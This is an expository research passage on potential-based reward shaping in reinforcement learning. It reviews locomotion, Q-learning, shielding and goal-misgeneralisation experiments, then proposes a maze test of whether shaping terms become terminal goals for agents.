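Recorded failures and learned rewards are evidence about what a training signal contains. Finding out what a shaping term does to an agent requires training matched agents with and without it. Many researchers have made this comparison but have mostly measured how fast and how well the agents learn. Other experiments have tested what trained agents pursue in new environments, but without shaping terms.

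### A running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), researchers at MIT trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used PPO to train a network that controlled ten leg joints. The robot's basic reward was for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for problems such as jerky movements and falling over. The researchers added three hints about posture: keep the torso upright, keep the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and keep the legs symmetrical without turning them in or out.

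One group of agents got only the basic reward. A second group also got the hints as state bonuses, and a third got the same hints as potentials. Each group had ten training runs, and the researchers compared the groups on the basic reward alone.

| | Basic reward only | Hints as state bonuses | Hints as potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final basic reward | middle | slightly lower | slightly higher |
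| Variance between the ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average body height | not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |
| Legs | turned inward | straight | straight |

The heights are what we would expect if the state bonus had added a terminal value to the task. The bonus gave the robot a reward of up to 2 at every step for holding the target height, and the robot held it almost exactly. With the potential, the robot gained reward for approaching the target of 0.6 metres and lost it for moving away, and it ran about 4 centimetres above that target. Without a height for the unshaped group, though, we can't tell whether the basic reward favours 0.639 metres.

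The shaping was not quite policy-invariant because the researchers left the discount factor out of the shaping term, although the agents discounted at 0.99. They had found training unstable with the factor included. As in Parr's example, leaving it out adds a small state bonus, here one hundredth of the potential at each step. For height, the bonus is at most 0.01, a two-hundredth of what the second group received.

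The result for the legs is harder to interpret, because a potential should not change which way of running is best, yet the agents with potentials ran with straight legs and the unshaped agents did not. The researchers think that turning the legs inward gave the unshaped agents more sideways stability early in training, when they often fell. The habit persisted and later made fast turns difficult. The hints seem to have steered the other agents away from this habit, and those with potentials also earned slightly more basic reward. A potential can therefore have a lasting effect on a network's behaviour by helping it find a better policy, without the network valuing straight legs in themselves. Testing whether the network does value them would require a situation where straight legs were no longer useful.

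The researchers also observed that the rewards from the potentials stayed centred on zero during training, while the agents quickly maximised the state bonuses. They took this as support for the theory, but the rewards from the potentials would centre on zero under any policy, because differences of potentials cancel over a long run.

A better test was to vary the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value. This made little difference to agents with potentials. Agents with large state bonuses ran less well because they pursued the bonuses instead, and the bonus for an upright torso hurt performance most because a runner has to lean and sway. The theorem predicts this contrast, because a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential, but multiplying a state bonus by ten makes it count ten times as much against the task reward.

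### Perfect hints that don't help

A potential can be exactly right and still be useless to a learner. For the Q-learning table described earlier, a potential works like a set of starting estimates, so its effect depends on the estimates already in the table and on the ordinary reward for each step. Müller and Kudenko derived a condition from the first update. The estimate for an action rises only if

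reward + shaping term > (1 − γ) × starting estimate

If every step has a reward of −1 and the estimates start at 0, a step towards the goal with a shaping reward of 0.3 still has a total reward of −0.7. The estimate for that step falls, so the agent tries something else next time.

To make up for this, they suggest adding a constant to every non-final potential. With γ = 0.95, a constant of −20 adds 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1 to each ordinary step, which cancels the step reward of −1. The constant −20 is also the return from wandering forever at −1 per step. In effect, the learner's initial value estimates are those for never finishing, so any progress stands out.

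Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. They added different constants to the potential, which did not change how it ranked the squares. When only the goal had a reward, the agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps if the constant matched their starting value estimates, and otherwise made no visible progress.

With a reward of −1 per step and the matching constant, the agent learned very quickly in some runs but got stuck in others, repeatedly stepping into a square where an earlier run had timed out. The constant of −20 adds 20 to the reward for a run's last step, including when a run times out, because the final potential has to be 0. The agent would have received the extra 20 wherever it was when time ran out, but the table has an entry for each square and none for the time left, so the agent credited the 20 to the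 square.

Such an agent looks as if it values the square for its own sake, even though the potential gives no policy a higher return for going there. Müller and Kudenko expect random exploration to correct the mistake eventually, but it did not during their training runs.

They also trained agents with DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones when the constant lowered each step's reward or left it unchanged, but barely learned when the constant raised it. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. Only two versions solved the task reliably, and the better one used the constant that cancels that penalty. The DQN agents did not get stuck at time limits as the table-based agents had.

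Müller and Kudenko's later method, described in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, builds this lesson into the potential. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal. A second network turns these judgements into a potential that never exceeds 0.9. Reaching the goal is worth 1, so the step that reaches it always has a shaped reward of at least 0.1. The limit isn't needed for policy invariance, but it makes the goal attractive to an agent that is still learning. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on simulated robot tasks, despite errors in the small model's judgements.

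The quality of a potential matters most to an agent that does not look ahead. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) trained robots with a discount factor of 0, using a value function from simulation as the potential in their main test. When that function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a short-sighted agent can only follow the potential, whether or not it leads to the goal.

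### Potentials that led to worse policies

A potential can also leave an agent with a worse policy at the end of training, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) found in *RECREG*. Their agent has a task policy trained to earn reward and a backup policy trained only to avoid breaking a safety rule. A shield program checks each action the task policy proposes and hands control to the backup policy if the estimated risk is too high. The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for breaking the rule. This signal is as sparse as a single reward at a distant goal, so Goodall and Belardinelli tried adding potentials to it.

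The first potential rose as the agent came closer to breaking the rule, so approaching a violation added to the cost. The second was the number of steps needed to return to a position where the agent was no longer partway towards a violation. On one grid task, learning with the first potential was slightly less stable and settled on a worse policy, while learning with the second was more stable and reached the best policy.

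The first potential did more harm to a simpler table-based learner, which has no shield and subtracts a multiple of the cost from its reward. That learner learned the safest possible policy and earned no task reward. The second potential improved both its safety and its task performance. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that small changes to the cost can upset the balance between safety and task performance.

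The theorem may not cover the shielded agent. As described, the cost is undiscounted until a violation occurs, while the shaping term uses a γ below 1. Under the formula for mismatched discount factors, each step spent at a high potential then slightly reduces the cost. With the first potential, this amounts to a bonus for lingering near a violation. But the second potential has the same fault and worked well, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

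A multiple of a potential-based term is still potential-based, so the theorem applies to the simpler learner if it discounts everything by the same γ and the program handles the end of each run correctly. In that case, the collapse would have to come from the learning process. For a tabular learner, the first potential is equivalent to starting with pessimistic estimates for risky positions, and an agent that avoids those positions may never gather the experience to correct the estimates.

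None of these results contradicts the theorem about which policies have the highest return, because the experiments measure which policy a learner reaches from a given start in a limited time. Poor performance with a potential is therefore weak evidence that the agent has acquired a new terminal goal, since it may just have learned less about the task.

A learner with limited abilities may do better with an added end. In 2009 and 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function that would lead such a learner to serve its designer's goal best, and the best ones they found rewarded means as well as the goal itself. This agrees with Sutton and Barto's view that the best reward need not be a statement of the goal. But Singh and colleagues judged each reward function by how well the learner served the goal while receiving the reward, so their results don't show whether a learner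 would keep pursuing the means after the reward stopped.

### Goals that come apart in new surroundings

Research on goal misgeneralisation comes closer to that question. It studies agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue a goal their designer did not intend. In a well-known example, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent generally went for the gem.

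Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of that maze. They trained 100 of these agents to reach the yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set each network's initial weights and training mazes. Most of the 100 preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line.

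Computers store a yellow pixel as high values for red and green and a low value for blue, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red values or the green ones. Both methods work equally well in training, and the choice between them seems arbitrary. An agent that uses the green values may go to a green line, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for lines.

Another experiment trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. Agents that do equally well in training can therefore pursue different things, and some of these differences are rare enough that a small experiment would miss them.

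These agents never received a shaping term, and they pursued parts of the goal's appearance rather than steps towards it. For shaping, it matters more what happens to something an agent has learned to pursue when the reward moves elsewhere.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with successive goals. The agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes, seeing each maze as an image. Reaching the goal object ended the run with a reward of 1, and every other step incurred a penalty of 0.1. The training goals came in three colours and four shapes.

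For each of the 12 combinations, Brown and Young trained one agent for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal. The main analysis used all 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. To fit and test a model of the results, they added 190 agents, for a total of 298. The added agents' training mazes sometimes also contained a distractor, an object with no reward.

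The researchers tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen. They ran each of the 276 pairs 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents' choices were largely consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chose object A over object B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), the same formula that reward learners apply to human choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time.

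Agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage of training. One agent, trained first on a blue object and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and objects with the first goal's shape, and had also come to value crosses. To check whether this pattern was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained identically except that another feature replaced it. The first group valued the feature much more, even though the second stage had never rewarded it.

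A feature shared by both goals became more valuable, while the feature new to the second goal gained less value than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already went towards red things had less to learn about crosses when its new goal was a red cross.

### How the model explains persistence

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which ten numbers, called latent variables, stand in for the 4.8 million parameters of each network. The numbers determine how much an agent values each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

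p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v))

The model simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the latent variables to increase p plus τ times the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is, so the entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The adjustment is proportional to 1 − τv and stops when the goal's value, v, reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698 gives a value of 1.43, at which the agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

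In a simplified version, every feature's value starts at 0, all features are learned equally fast, and training on one doesn't affect the others. Training on a blue diamond then raises the values of blue and diamond to 0.72 each. The table shows the values after a second stage.

| Feature | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
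| Blue | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Red | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

In the first column, blue and diamond keep their values because neither feature appears in the second stage. In the second column, a red cross is already worth 0.72 when the second stage begins. Red and cross share the remaining 0.72 equally, so cross ends up with half the value it would have gained alone. Reversing the two stages swaps the values of diamond and cross.

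The full model also has a table of 55 numbers that describe how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. Brown and Young fitted a single table to all the agents. Shapes mattered more than colours, and the cross mattered most.

Brown and Young scored the model by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.368 for random guessing. It also predicted the choices of two-stage agents after they had fitted it only to one-stage agents. A version that treated the two stages as simultaneous did almost as well, scoring 0.153, so the order of the goals explains little of the variation.

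Brown and Young's experiment was limited to one type of network, one learning method and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. They suggest that the many related combinations of goals partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change what an agent prefers.

### What successive goals imply for shaping

The first goal in these experiments was a real goal with its own reward, and reaching it ended the run, whereas passing through a waypoint does not. The result is direct evidence that a network can keep pursuing something after the reward for it has stopped, but only indirect evidence about shaping terms.

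The closest parallel is with a state bonus that the designer later removes. The bonus gives the waypoint a value, and if the waypoint still lies on the way to the goal, the remaining training is unlikely to reduce that value. In Brown and Young's model, training lowers the value of an unrewarded object when it competes with the goal, as a distractor does. A waypoint doesn't compete with the goal if going to it never lowers the agent's return.

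A potential penalizes the agent for leaving the waypoint, and this penalty supplies a correction during the same training. Brown and Young's agents had no such penalty, and their model has no term for one. Their results therefore don't contradict the view that a network fully trained with a potential will value the waypoint only as a means. But they do suggest a risk in removing the potential before the network has learned the effect of the penalty.

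### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no direct test in which agents trained with a potential-based shaping term later face a situation where the shaped state no longer helps. Such a test may exist.

The experiment itself would not be difficult. It would need many random mazes so that the agents learn to recognise walls and doors, but the four-place building is enough to explain the design. The experimenters would train these groups:

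- agents with no shaping
- agents with a potential of 1.11 at W, which adds 1 when the agent enters and subtracts 1.11 when it leaves
- agents with a state bonus of 1 for entering W
- agents that start with either the potential or the state bonus and lose it halfway through training

The two kinds of shaping give the same reward for entering W and differ only in the penalty for leaving. A bonus of 1 is below the threshold of about 2.1 at which looping earns more than finishing. The best policy in every group is therefore to go straight through W to the goal, and well-trained agents from all the groups should behave the same before the test.

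*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) provides a precedent for removing the shaping, describing a potential that fades during training. After I of H planned runs, the program multiplies the shaping by (H − I)/H. This factor changes only between runs, so the shaping rewards within each run still cancel. Stopping the shaping suddenly would be a harsher test, because the critic would need time to adjust.

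The test would repeat the earlier one, but with the W–G door walled up and an exit from L worth 2. The experimenters would stop all learning beforehand and use a kind of exit the agents already know. The table shows where an agent starting at S would go if it had absorbed nothing, the whole shaping term, or only the reward for entering W.

| Training | Absorbed nothing | Absorbed the whole term | Absorbed only the reward for entering |
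|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | exit through L | – | – |
| Potential | exit through L | exit through L | W |
| State bonus | exit through L | W | W |
| Potential, later removed | exit through L | exit through L | W |
| State bonus, later removed | exit through L | W | W |

The most important comparison is between the agents with the potential and those with no shaping. If both groups leave through L equally often, the potential has added no detectable end. If the agents with the potential go to W more often, a policy-invariant term has become an end for them. This comparison also accounts for agents that head to W out of habit.

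The agents with the state bonus are a control for the test itself. If they also leave through L as often as the unshaped agents, either networks of this kind don't absorb shaping terms or the test can't detect when they do, and we could conclude little from the result for the potential.

An agent that absorbed part of the penalty for leaving would have a surplus of less than 1 per visit to W. With an exit reward of 2, it would prefer W only if the surplus exceeded about 0.34. Lowering the exit reward to 0.2 would reveal a surplus as small as 0.034.

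They would also have to allow for accidental visits. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents on their way to one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. A similar check with an unmarked waypoint would show how often agents cross that spot by chance. Run length would help distinguish agents that seek W from agents that are lost.

Each group would need many training runs. With 100 agents per group, a difference of 20 percentage points would be fairly clear. But a trait found in only one agent in 500 would be absent from a group that size about 82% of the time.

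Testing the agents at several points during training would help identify the cause of any effect. If a potential affects the network mainly while the critic is still learning to cancel it, the preference for W should appear early and then fade. The agents that lose their shaping halfway through training would show whether a preference formed by then persists without it.

As before, only a shortened run could distinguish an agent that absorbed the whole potential from one that absorbed nothing. But if the agents had seen runs end at W in training, with the final potential correctly set to 0, they could have learned that entering W on the last step earns nothing.

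Looking inside the network might be the only way to tell the two apart. Brown and Young mention Mini and colleagues (2023), who looked inside a maze-solving network and identified circuits involved in its motivation. Similar methods could test whether the part of a shaped network that chooses actions represents the potential. Finding the potential in layers shared with the critic would not be enough, because the critic has to represent it anyway.
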